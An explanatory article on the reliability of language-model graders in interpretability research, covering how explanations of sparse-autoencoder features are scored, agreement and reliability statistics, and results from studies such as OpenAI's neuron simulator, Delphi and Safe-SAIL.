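# How reliable are language models as graders in interpretability studies?

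## What a grader model does in an interpretability study

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work on language models starts from features. A feature, which some papers call a latent, is a direction or unit inside the network that becomes active on some inputs and not on others. To find features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs, some with 131,000 features or more, in which fewer than 60 features were typically active at once.

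Nobody can read that many features by hand, so language models do most of the reading. One model, the explainer, writes a short explanation of what a feature responds to. The grader, which may be the same model, scores or labels the feature or its explanation. Papers also call the grader a judge, scorer or annotator. When a study concludes that one SAE is easier to interpret than another, or that a model contains a certain number of safety-related features, the conclusion usually depends on the grader's output.

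### From a feature to a grade

As an invented example, suppose researchers want to explain feature 2,041 in an SAE. They run a large body of ordinary text through the model and record where the feature is active. It is active on a medicine label that allows no more than eight tablets a day, a plate giving a lift's maximum load, an airline's 10 kg limit for cabin bags, and a rule that essays over 2,000 words lose marks. The explainer reads some of these passages, with the active words marked, and writes "statements of a maximum permitted amount". The grader then receives this explanation and a task.

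The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built used a text sample of 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The explainer received 40 passages of 32 tokens each. The grader received five passages at a time and had to return only a list of ones and zeros. They estimated that explaining a million features would cost about $200, while grading the explanations on 100 passages each would cost nearly $6,000 with a model of the same size. Repeating every grading call would multiply the $6,000. Some protocols use far fewer passages. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one in which GPT-4 writes an explanation from five passages and GPT-3.5 then predicts the feature's activity on ten others, half of them strongly activating and half random.

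### Three questions that look alike

A grader's task can be any of three quite different things.

**Does the explanation predict when the feature is active?** The grader receives passages without the activation record and uses only the explanation to predict when the feature is active. A program then scores the explanation by comparing these predictions with the record. In simulation, the grader predicts how strongly the feature activates. In detection, it judges whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether the marked words do. The explanation of feature 2,041 does well if it leads the grader to answer yes for the text on the lift's load plate and no for a notice that the lift is out of order.

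**Does the feature concern a given topic, such as safety?** Checking a grader's answer requires a definition of the topic and people who know how to apply it, because activation records cannot settle the question. Tablet doses and lift loads probably count as safety, but cabin bags and essays probably do not.

A grader model can also judge whether two explanations of a feature mean the same thing. For feature 2,041, a second explainer might have written "upper limits on quantities", and a third "rules and regulations". *DECODE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures in automated explanation, scores agreement separately from prediction. For each of 16,384 features of the open-weight model Gemma-2-9b, it records three explanations, three prediction scores for each explanation, and one consensus score for how far the explainers agree. A high consensus score does not show that the explanations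 are right, since all three explainers can make the same mistake.

The answers do differ in practice. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemma-2-9b feature whose published explanation was about coding syntax and web development. A text written to fit that explanation did not activate the feature, but a text written to fit a narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. A grader deciding whether this is a programming feature would correctly answer yes given either explanation, even though the published one failed to predict what activates the feature. A topic grader can also be wrong, because if it sees only the explanation, it inherits the explainer's errors.

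### Score, confidence and label

Suppose a grader rates how far feature 2,041 concerns safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns 0.5. This is a soft score. A binary label is a yes or no, which the grader can give directly or the researcher can make by choosing a cut-off and counting any soft score at or above it as yes. Feature 2,041 would join the list of safety features with a cut-off of 0.5, but not with one of 0.6.

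Confidence is a separate number that estimates how likely the grader's own judgement is to be right. A grader that has seen twenty passages, ten about doses and loads and ten about bags and essays, might return a score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0.95. The feature is clearly borderline, and more passages would hardly change the score. A grader that has seen no passages, only an explanation cut down to the single word "limits", might return 0.5 with a confidence of 0.2, because the word could refer to speed limits or to calculus. This 0.5 is a placeholder, and seeing the passages might change it to 0.1 or 0.9. A researcher who stores only the score cannot distinguish the two cases, even though the first needs a sharper definition of "safety" and the second needs more evidence in the prompt.

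Prompts used in practice sometimes combine the rating and the grader's uncertainty in one number. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), an audit of explanation scores, uses an existing prompt that has the grader rate passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express a concept. The prompt includes the instruction "If uncertain, choose a lower rating", so a 0 can mean either that the concept is absent or that the grader could not tell. The study's simulation prompt requires numbers from 0 to 10 and its detection prompt requires ones and zeros, so one pipeline uses both soft scores and binary labels.

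A grader's stated confidence is also text that the model generates, and it may be wrong. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that are right. If a grader is well calibrated, nine in ten of the judgements it makes at 0.9 confidence are right.

### How the answer gets chosen

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw value z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these values into probabilities in proportion to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the grader is about to grade the cabin-bag passage, and at temperature 1 it gives the token "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the answer is always 1. Researchers usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. Sampled decoding draws the token at random from these probabilities, so on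 average two calls in five return 0. A lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. At 0.5, the probability of "1" rises from 0.6 to 0.69.

The flip rate is how often two identical calls return different labels. For this passage at temperature 1, it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. On commercial services, the flip rate stays slightly above zero even with greedy decoding, which should eliminate it, according to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). That paper tested graders on general judging tasks and named floating-point variation and the batching of requests on the server as likely causes. The flip rate is unknown in other studies, such as *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which has GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 classify cases from engineering code. Its configuration sets neither a temperature nor a random seed, and it keeps only one valid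 answer per grader and case, so the flip rate can't be calculated from the stored answers.

A probability of 0.6 on "1" gives more information than the answer "1" alone, and Paulo and colleagues suggest using these probabilities to estimate how certain the grader is. They do not remove the ambiguity described above, because 0.6 may reflect a borderline passage or a grader with too little information. They are also not always available. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* used GPT-3.5 as the grader because OpenAI's public service returned token probabilities for that model but not for GPT-4.

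### Repeatable, stable, correct

Calling a grader reliable can mean at least three things. The narrowest is repeatability, which means that the same model gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt about the same feature again. A broader one is stability under design changes, which means that each feature keeps its score when the researcher changes something that should not matter much, such as which activating passages the explainer saw, which model served as explainer, or how the explanation is worded. Van der Ben and colleagues vary all of these, as well as the source of the text, while keeping the grader fixed. The third is agreement between the grader's answers and those of human raters.

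Repeatability and stability are part of what statisticians call reliability, meaning that a measurement comes out the same when it should. Agreement with people is evidence of validity, meaning that the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. The strength of that evidence depends on what the grader is asked. For the topic question, a careful human reading comes close to defining the right answer. For the prediction question, the activation record does so instead, but even then a good score needs checking. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that simple rules could equal or beat language-model graders without reading the explanation, by exploiting how the test passages were put together. A score that such a rule can match is not, by itself, evidence that the explanation is good.

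Papers define reliability differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, counts the validity of judgements as one of four components of reliability, so readers cannot tell from the word alone what a study measured.

A grader can be repeatable without agreeing with people. If it labels a feature as safety-related whenever the explanation contains the word "maximum", it will give the same wrong answer about the cabin-bag rule every time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives a similar example for graders that compare two chatbot replies. A grader that always prefers the reply in position A would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would have nothing to do with quality. Greedy decoding can also hide how uncertain a grader is, because a grader with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two labels gives the same label on every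 call, just as one with 0.99 and 0.01 does.

Agreement between several graders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share the same errors. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, found that three model graders agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did. But the models shared a pattern of judgment that differed from the humans', and even the best of them followed the human ranking only loosely. Legal reasoning is very different from SAE features, but model graders could share errors there too.

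Repeatability still matters. If the score of feature 2,041 varies widely when the call is repeated, a single score cannot be a good guide to the feature, regardless of how people would judge it.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a grader and a person each label 100 features as safety-related or not. They agree that 10 features are safety-related and that 75 are not. The grader alone labels another 10 as safety-related, and the person alone labels the remaining 5 as safety-related.

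**Percent agreement** is the share of items with matching labels, here 85 out of 100. It is easy to understand, but it makes raters look more reliable than they are, because two raters who both say no most of the time will often match by chance.

**Cohen's kappa** removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own share of yeses but assigned them at random. The grader answers yes for 20% of the features and the person for 15%, so pₑ = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71, and κ = 0.14 / 0.29, or about 0.48. The raters' agreement is therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Its value also depends partly on how rare the yeses are.

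**Spearman correlation** suits soft scores. It compares the order in which two raters place the items and ignores the size of the gaps. With n items and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a grader ranks five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a person ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Paulo and colleagues use this measure to compare their scores with human ratings on a four-step scale, a sensible choice when the two scales differ. The drawback is that ρ is blind to level. A grader that halves every score keeps a perfect ρ with its former self, and yet a cut-off of 0.5 would now turn almost every yes into a no.

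**Intraclass correlation (ICC)** applies when each feature has several scores, for instance from repeated calls or from different explainers. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose the variance between features is 0.04, and repeated scores of the same feature have a variance of 0.01. The ICC is then 0.8. If the variance within features also rises to 0.04, the ICC falls to 0.5. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen explain in *Intraclass correlation* (2019) that below 0.5, the unwanted variation is larger than the differences the researcher wants to see. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC of 0.75 or above as good and one below 0.5 as poor, but Liljequist and colleagues add that what is good enough depends on the use.

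The intraclass correlation (ICC) has several versions. ICC(1,1) treats repeated scores as interchangeable, which fits random draws of passages. ICC(2,1) also counts systematic shifts as unwanted variation, such as when one explainer's explanations all score 0.1 higher than another's. With real data, either version can be slightly below zero when features differ from each other by less than we would expect from noise alone.

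A low ICC can occur because the features are nearly alike, even when the grader's scores are not erratic. If the variance between features is only 0.0025, the same within-feature variance of 0.01 gives an ICC of 0.2. The grader is as consistent as it was when the ICC was 0.8, but that is no longer consistent enough to tell the features apart.

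## OpenAI's neuron simulator: soft scores from token probabilities

Much of today's practice goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to grade the explanations. Neurons are units built into the network, unlike features from an SAE. The grader, which they call a simulator, predicts a separate activation for each token of a passage.

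### Reading a prediction from the probabilities

The prompt lists the passage one token per line, with the word "unknown" after each token, where the activation would be. A few solved examples for other neurons appear before the passage, with whole numbers from 0 to 10 in place of "unknown". The researchers produced those numbers by setting negative activations to zero, scaling the rest to a range of 0 to 10 and converting them to integers.

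The scoring program takes GPT-4's predictions from its token probabilities, not from a written answer. When a language model processes a text, it computes probabilities for the next token at every position, even where the text already supplies that token. The program looks up these probabilities at each "unknown". After the solved examples, much of the probability there should fall on numbers. One pass through the model therefore gives a prediction for every token in the passage. Because the prompt never shows an activation for this passage, an early mistake can't affect later predictions.

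From the 15 most probable tokens at each position, the program keeps the integers from 0 to 10 and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The prediction is the expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities:

E = Σ k × p(k), for k from 0 to 10

If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 2, 0.3 to 5 and 0.2 to 8, the expected value is 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.2 = 4.1. With greedy decoding, the model would write 2, and the probabilities of 5 and 8 would have no effect. With sampled decoding, it would write 2, 5 or 8, and the average over many calls would slowly approach 4.1. Single answers have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so even an average of 25 calls would typically be off by almost 0.5.

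The expected value also changes more smoothly than the greedy answer. If a slight rewording of the prompt moved the probabilities to 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, the expected value would rise from 4.1 to 4.4, while the greedy answer would jump from 2 to 5. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the simulator's predictions as integers, which would remove this advantage, but the expected value is usually not a whole number.

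The prediction still doesn't show how certain the grader is. A grader that puts all its probability on 4 would predict 4, almost the same as the far less certain grader in the example. The rescaling can also hide a failed prompt. If the three numbers together had only a tenth of the probability and the rest went to ordinary words, the prediction would still be 4.1.

### From predictions to a score

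The score of an explanation is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

r = Σ(eᵢ − ē)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(eᵢ − ē)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here eᵢ is the predicted activation on token i, aᵢ is the real activation, and ē and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

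Suppose the invented feature 2,041, "statements of a maximum permitted amount", has real activations of 8, 4, 0 and 0 on the four words of "Maximum load eight persons". The simulator gives "Maximum" the probabilities from the example above, and assigns all the probability to 5 for "load" and to 0 for the other two words. With expected values, the predictions are 4.1, 5, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.84. With greedy answers and the same explanation, grader and text, the predictions are 2, 5, 0 and 0, and the score falls to 0.55.

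Like Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation ignores the overall level of the predictions, but the choice of text can affect it strongly. Most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of passages may contain hardly any activations to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and those with the strongest activations. The audit discussed later covers how much a score changes when the passages change.

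### What the scores measured

Most of the scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives the average as 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said in its announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

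A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong, that the simulator applies a good explanation badly, or that the neuron responds to so many unrelated things that no short explanation fits. To investigate the last possibility, the researchers searched one layer for directions that were easier to explain than its neurons. They repeatedly wrote an explanation for a direction and then adjusted the direction to raise its score. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for the resulting directions, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that the low scores were partly due to the choice of neurons as features. But the researchers reported the same score that the search optimised, so some of the gain may come from directions that suit GPT-4's way of predicting.

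The researchers also compared the scores with human judgement, partly because an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations through wording that means little to a person. Contractors wrote explanations and evaluated others, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. This supports the scores' ranking of explanations, but it does not show whether an explanation with a score of 0.8 is right, since people can prefer the better of two poor explanations. GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, and its simulations, though better than those of smaller models, also fell short of human quality.

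A more demanding test replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much its output changes. Bills and colleagues call this ablation scoring:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations / change in output with the neuron's average activation)

The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than a constant. Because this test takes a lot of compute, the team mostly used correlation, after finding it a reasonable substitute.

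Other researchers were less satisfied with correlation. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, an open research group, describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only the word "stop" is too broad, but it can still score well, because the simulator catches every real activation and the false alarms lower the score only slightly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited explanations with scores of at least 0.8. Neurons activated on 64% of the texts where the explanations implied they should (precision), and the explanations covered only half of the texts that did activate the neurons (recall). The auditors also swapped activations between inputs to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the explanation implied, and found little effect. Even the best scores in OpenAI's dataset are therefore weak evidence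 about what a neuron does on new text.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

The correlation score is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which several model agents explain neurons together, defines its score as the Pearson correlation between simulated and real activations on held-out text. But the original way of getting the simulated activations requires the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which OpenAI stopped providing for the relevant models.

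OpenAI's replacement has the grader write out every token of the passage together with a number. According to *Activation Server*, the guide to a later OpenAI tool, this is much slower and less reliable, because the grader may break the required format or copy the passage incorrectly. For many requests, the program then logs an error and returns zero for every token. Anyone who reads only the scores could mistake those zeros for a confident prediction that the feature is inactive, when the grader made no usable prediction. If every passage fails, the correlation is undefined, because constant predictions make the formula divide by zero.

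When the grader writes activations as numbers, its earlier answers also stay in its context, so one wrong number can influence the next. OpenAI's replacement uses greedy decoding, so it again loses information, as in the example where 4.1 became 2.

The term "simulation" now covers different procedures. Van der Ben and colleagues use it for their score, following Bills and colleagues, but their prompt asks Gemini Flash to write one number for each text, such as 3.5 or 8.2, and doesn't list tokens to rate. This prompt and OpenAI's original program may give different scores even if the explanation and the grader's ability are the same.

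Writing a number for every token is expensive as well. EleutherAI found that simulation used about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens to grade one explanation on five passages, while yes-or-no grading used fewer than 800 prompt tokens and about 12 output tokens. At July 2024 prices, simulation for a million features would have cost $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with $2,540 for the yes-or-no methods. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.61, so the cheaper methods only partly reproduce simulation's results.

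### Safe-SAIL: predicting segments in place of tokens

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of simulation that still scores by correlation but needs fewer predictions. It applies this method in explaining 1,758 safety-related features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. The grader receives an explanation and a text divided into numbered segments, and labels each segment "activate" or "non-activate". The score is the correlation between these labels and the segments' real activity.

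Suppose a text has four segments, and the feature is active in the first, third and fourth. If the grader marks only the first and third, the correlation is 0.58 instead of 1. Because one wrong answer lowers the correlation this much in a short text, the method needs many texts to separate good explanations from very good ones.

Weng and colleagues tested it on 1,058 safety-related features from one layer, with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, as the grader. They drew 20 texts from each range of activation strength that had enough. With eight segments per text, the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from token-by-token simulation, and the grader generated about 55% fewer tokens. Most of the reduction came from shorter reasoning, since QwQ-32B produced very long responses when it had to predict every token at once.

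A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variance in one score unexplained by the other (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). That is probably good enough to compare the averages of large groups of features, but a single feature near a cut-off could pass with one method and fail with the other. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a best guess when not confident, so a segment label does not show whether the grader was guessing.

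In the baseline for this comparison, QwQ-32B wrote out a number for each token. Weng and colleagues also ran OpenAI's original method, which takes the probability-weighted sum of the numbers from 0 to 10. They could do so because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities, which commercial services may hide.

### Ratings that the grader writes out

Many graders don't predict activations but rate how well an explanation fits, using a written scale called a rubric. In a well-known example, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used Claude 3 Opus to compare explanations of SAE features with passages that activated those features. A score of 0 meant that the explanation was irrelevant to the whole passage, and a 1 meant that it was only vaguely related or was unrelated to the text near the marked words. A 2 meant that it was loosely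 related to the marked words or related to the text around them, and a 3 meant that it clearly identified the marked words.

One such rating has only four possible values. An average over many passages can take many more, but it does not recover all the information in the token probabilities. Suppose that on every passage the grader gives a rating of 3 a probability of 0.55 and a rating of 2 a probability of 0.45. The expected value is 2.55, but greedy decoding outputs 3 each time, so the average is 3 however many passages the researcher adds.

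A longer scale does not guarantee finer-grained scores. Weng and colleagues score how many unrelated concepts an explanation contains on a scale from 0 to 10. The average scores for the five SAEs they rated all lie between 1.2 and 1.7. The explanations may have been that similar, and averages do not show how many different numbers the grader used.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, directly counted the different values that scores took. The numbers are confidences stated in ordinary classification tasks, not rubric ratings from interpretability work, so the results show what may happen with feature graders but not how often. They compared seven ways of building a score, using nine models and three question sets, one of them biomedical. They excluded two pairs of model and question set because too many answers were unreadable, which left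 25.

In the simplest method, the model writes a yes-or-no label and its confidence in that label. Sun and colleagues convert this to a probability of yes, so a "no" with a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.05. The converted scores ranked the cases well, averaging 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a typical model used only six levels of certainty, and 58% of the cases shared the most common one, so there was often no cut-off that would keep the most certain 70% of answers.

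The other methods used paraphrases of the prompt or narrower sub-questions, with ten calls per case. Sun and colleagues combined the ten answers with a plain average or with weights learned from labelled examples. For the two models whose interfaces allowed it, they also read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| Method | Calls per case | Levels of certainty | Order of cases, compared with written confidence |
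|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 1 | 6 (median) | – |
| Token probabilities | 1 | 24 to 91 | Slightly better, in two models |
| Ten paraphrases, learned weights | 10 | Not reported | Better in 9 of 25 pairs |
| Ten sub-questions, learned weights | 10 | 228 (median) | Better in 4 of 25 pairs |

Token probabilities give the most information from a single call, but they also cluster, with between 65% and 94% above 0.99. Rescaling spread them out without changing the order of the cases. The other seven models did not expose probabilities.

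Asking for more decimal places only added noise. When Sun and colleagues requested confidences with three decimals, the order of cases got worse in all six pairs they tested.

Sub-questions gave the grader by far the most score levels, but the additional levels did not always improve its judgements. The extra calls mainly improved the ranking for weaker models, and made it slightly worse on average for models that were already right more than 90% of the time. Plain averaging did about as well as chance in the task about whether one sentence follows from another, because a high answer to some sub-questions was evidence for "no" and the answers cancelled out. Learned weights fixed this, but they required at least 155 labelled cases. To use them in a study of features, people would first have to label a sample by hand.

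## Detection and fuzzing: yes-or-no answers about text examples

Paulo and colleagues (ICML 2025) replaced the numerical answers used in simulation with yes-or-no answers. They reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so knowing whether it is active captures most of its behaviour. A good explanation should therefore let a reader separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Their two main tests, detection and fuzzing, are part of Delphi, the group's open-source software for writing and grading explanations.

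### One grading call

For detection, the grader receives an explanation of a feature and five texts in random order. It must reply with only a Python list, with a 1 for each text that activates the feature and a 0 for each that doesn't. For example, if the explanation is "statements of a maximum permitted amount", the five texts might be a lift's load plate, a weather report, a cabin-bag limit, a poem and a football result. The right answer would be [1,0,1,0,0]. The grader doesn't have to work out which words activate the feature.

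Fuzzing uses the same reply format, but double angle brackets mark some words in each text, and the grader judges whether the marks are right. A text gets a 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. On the lift's plate, marks around "Maximum load" should get a 1 and marks around "persons" a 0. According to the prompt, all, some or none of the five texts could be correctly marked.

The detection prompt in the paper is slightly muddled. The grader's task is to find the texts that have the feature, but the instructions also say to return a 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", which makes sense only for fuzzing. One of the solved examples has an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer is yes for a text about a tackle and a guard but no for one about a defensive end, although all three are football positions. A capable grader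 can probably still work out the task, but the example doesn't consistently show how strictly to read an explanation.

In the paper's main comparisons, each feature had 100 activating texts (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 texts that did not activate it. At five texts per call, each test required 40 calls per feature.

Versions of fuzzing differ in how they create incorrectly marked examples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes one that uses 70 activating texts per feature, with the right tokens marked in 50 and other tokens marked in 20. Chen examined the version run by Neuronpedia, a public database of features, which puts the incorrect marks in texts that do not activate the feature. This version is probably easier, because the grader can often reject such a text by its topic without considering the marks.

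### Unreadable answers

Each reply gives five answers in one list, so a misplaced comma can make all five unreadable. Chen ran Neuronpedia's prompt and answer-reading code with two open-weight graders at temperature 1. The code could not read 16 of 8,102 replies from Llama 3.1 70B, or 2,017 replies from Gemma 3 27B, a quarter of Gemma's total. Most of Gemma's unreadable replies had malformed lists, with errors such as stray text or doubled commas. Others never closed the list, ended it with a comma or gave the wrong number of answers.

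Chen compared two versions of the test and kept only the features that received a score in both. This left 386 of 500 features for Gemma. If the lost features were harder to explain than the rest, the average would be too high. Anyone comparing two graders therefore needs to know how many replies each one lost, as well as their average scores.

### From ten answers to one score

Suppose the grader judges ten texts for feature 2,041, which is active on five of them. It answers yes for four of those five, but also for two texts on which the feature is inactive, one stating a minimum age for a fairground ride and the other giving a recipe with exact amounts.

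| | Grader answers yes | Grader answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 4 | 1 |
| Feature inactive | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, here 7/10, or 0.70. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, here 4/6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of active texts that the grader finds, here 4/5, or 0.80. An explanation that is too broad tends to lower precision, while one that is too narrow lowers recall.

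When the two groups differ in size, balanced accuracy is safer than accuracy. It averages recall with the share of inactive texts that the grader correctly labels inactive, here (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70. The Neuronpedia runs that Chen studied typically have 20 active texts and five inactive ones. A grader that always answered yes would score 0.80 on accuracy in those runs but only 0.50 on balanced accuracy.

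Another common summary is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.73. Delphi's documentation lists F1 among the results of a default run, which uses only detection. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) also reports F1 from Delphi's detection test, with the model under study as its own grader. F1 is not directly comparable with accuracy. On equal numbers of active and inactive texts, a grader that always says yes gets an F1 of 0.67 but an accuracy of 0.50.

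Precision on a balanced test is also a poor guide to precision on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. If one text in 1,000 activates feature 2,041, a grader with the error rates above would give about 500 wrong yeses for every right one. Even if it wrongly accepted only 1% of inactive texts, it would give about 12 wrong yeses for every right one.

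Random inactive texts make the test even easier, because they rarely contain the words that activate the feature. An explanation as broad as the earlier "stop" example can then score as well as one that also gives the right context. Delphi now has an option to pick inactive texts that resemble the active ones in meaning.

### What a ranking measure needs

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. The ten texts form 25 pairs of one active and one inactive text. With only yes or no as ratings, the active text is rated higher in 12 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 11, so the AUC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70. This equals the balanced accuracy, as it always does with binary answers.

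AUC is more informative when the researcher computes it from graded ratings, such as the probability the grader gives to "1" for each text. Suppose these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.45 for the active texts, and 0.55, 0.52, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for the inactive ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, the yeses and noes are the same as before, but the AUC is 0.92, because the two wrong yeses were only just above the cut-off. If those two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98 instead, the AUC would be 0.60, although the binary answers would be the same.

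van der Ben and colleagues, whose audit a later section covers, define their detection and fuzzing scores as AUCs. Since their detection prompt requires ones and zeros, their detection AUC is simply balanced accuracy unless they also read the token probabilities. As with written activations, those probabilities can also depend on the earlier answers in the same list.

### The 2024 comparison of graders

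Paulo and colleagues compared three graders on the same explanations. The models are old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The table gives median scores, with the last row for features that received random explanations.

| Grader | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
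| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The smallest grader gave lower scores to identical explanations, so a score partly measures the grader's ability. Its fuzzing scores were 0.06 lower. In the same paper, two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B differed by half as much, with the 131,000-feature SAE scoring 0.76 and the 16,000-feature SAE scoring 0.73. When Chen graded features from these two SAEs with Llama 3.1 70B, the larger SAE scored 0.025 lower, with an interval from 0.056 lower to 0.008 higher. Chen's texts and explanations were different, but a gap of 0.03 is too small to rely on without repeating the test.

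Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 explanations against 700 texts. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The order of the three methods is uncertain because, with only 81 explanations, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.59 is roughly 0.43 to 0.72. The rating scale may also have favoured fuzzing, because its top rating was for explanations that describe which tokens are active.

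The tests can give very different scores to the same explanation. One explanation, about verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. With "is needed" marked, the grader could confirm that the words fit the explanation. Without the marks, it had to guess which of the many sentences with linking verbs would activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the grader had to pick out the active parts of each address. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores.

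### Can a grader pass without reading the explanation?

A grader can sometimes answer fuzzing questions correctly from the number or position of the marked tokens, without reading the text. In Neuronpedia's version, the software usually marks more tokens in inactive texts than in active ones, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 in the GPT-2 runs that Chen studied. A rule that is given the number of tokens marked in inactive texts, and answers no whenever a text has that many marked, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language-model graders averaged 0.838. The current version of Delphi has a similar flaw, because it marks the same position in every inactive text.

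But the graders do not seem to have relied on the count. When Chen gave the inactive texts marks copied from active ones, which reduced the counting rule to chance, Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. The scores of about 0.51 for random explanations in the 2024 comparison also suggest that graders use the explanation, since a grader relying on the marks alone would have scored well there too. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked. Those texts may have been harder to judge, but Llama accepted them only 4 points less often.

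### An agent and human experts take the test

If detection and fuzzing reward good explanations, investigating a feature more carefully should raise its explanation's score. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this in 2026 on features from Gemma-2-2B. They first checked 50 of Delphi's explanations against five criteria of their own, including brevity, clear scope and coverage of edge cases, and 19 failed. Seven covered the feature's activations poorly. Another seven described the input when the feature's effect on the model's next word would have explained it better. Three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong.

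They then built an agent that could write test sentences, amplify a feature while the model generated text, and score and revise its own explanations. Interpretability researchers also wrote explanations, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and amplify features. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and graded all three sets of explanations. The results for 27 features include an embedding score, which uses a small model to measure how similar the explanation and the texts are in meaning.

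| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |

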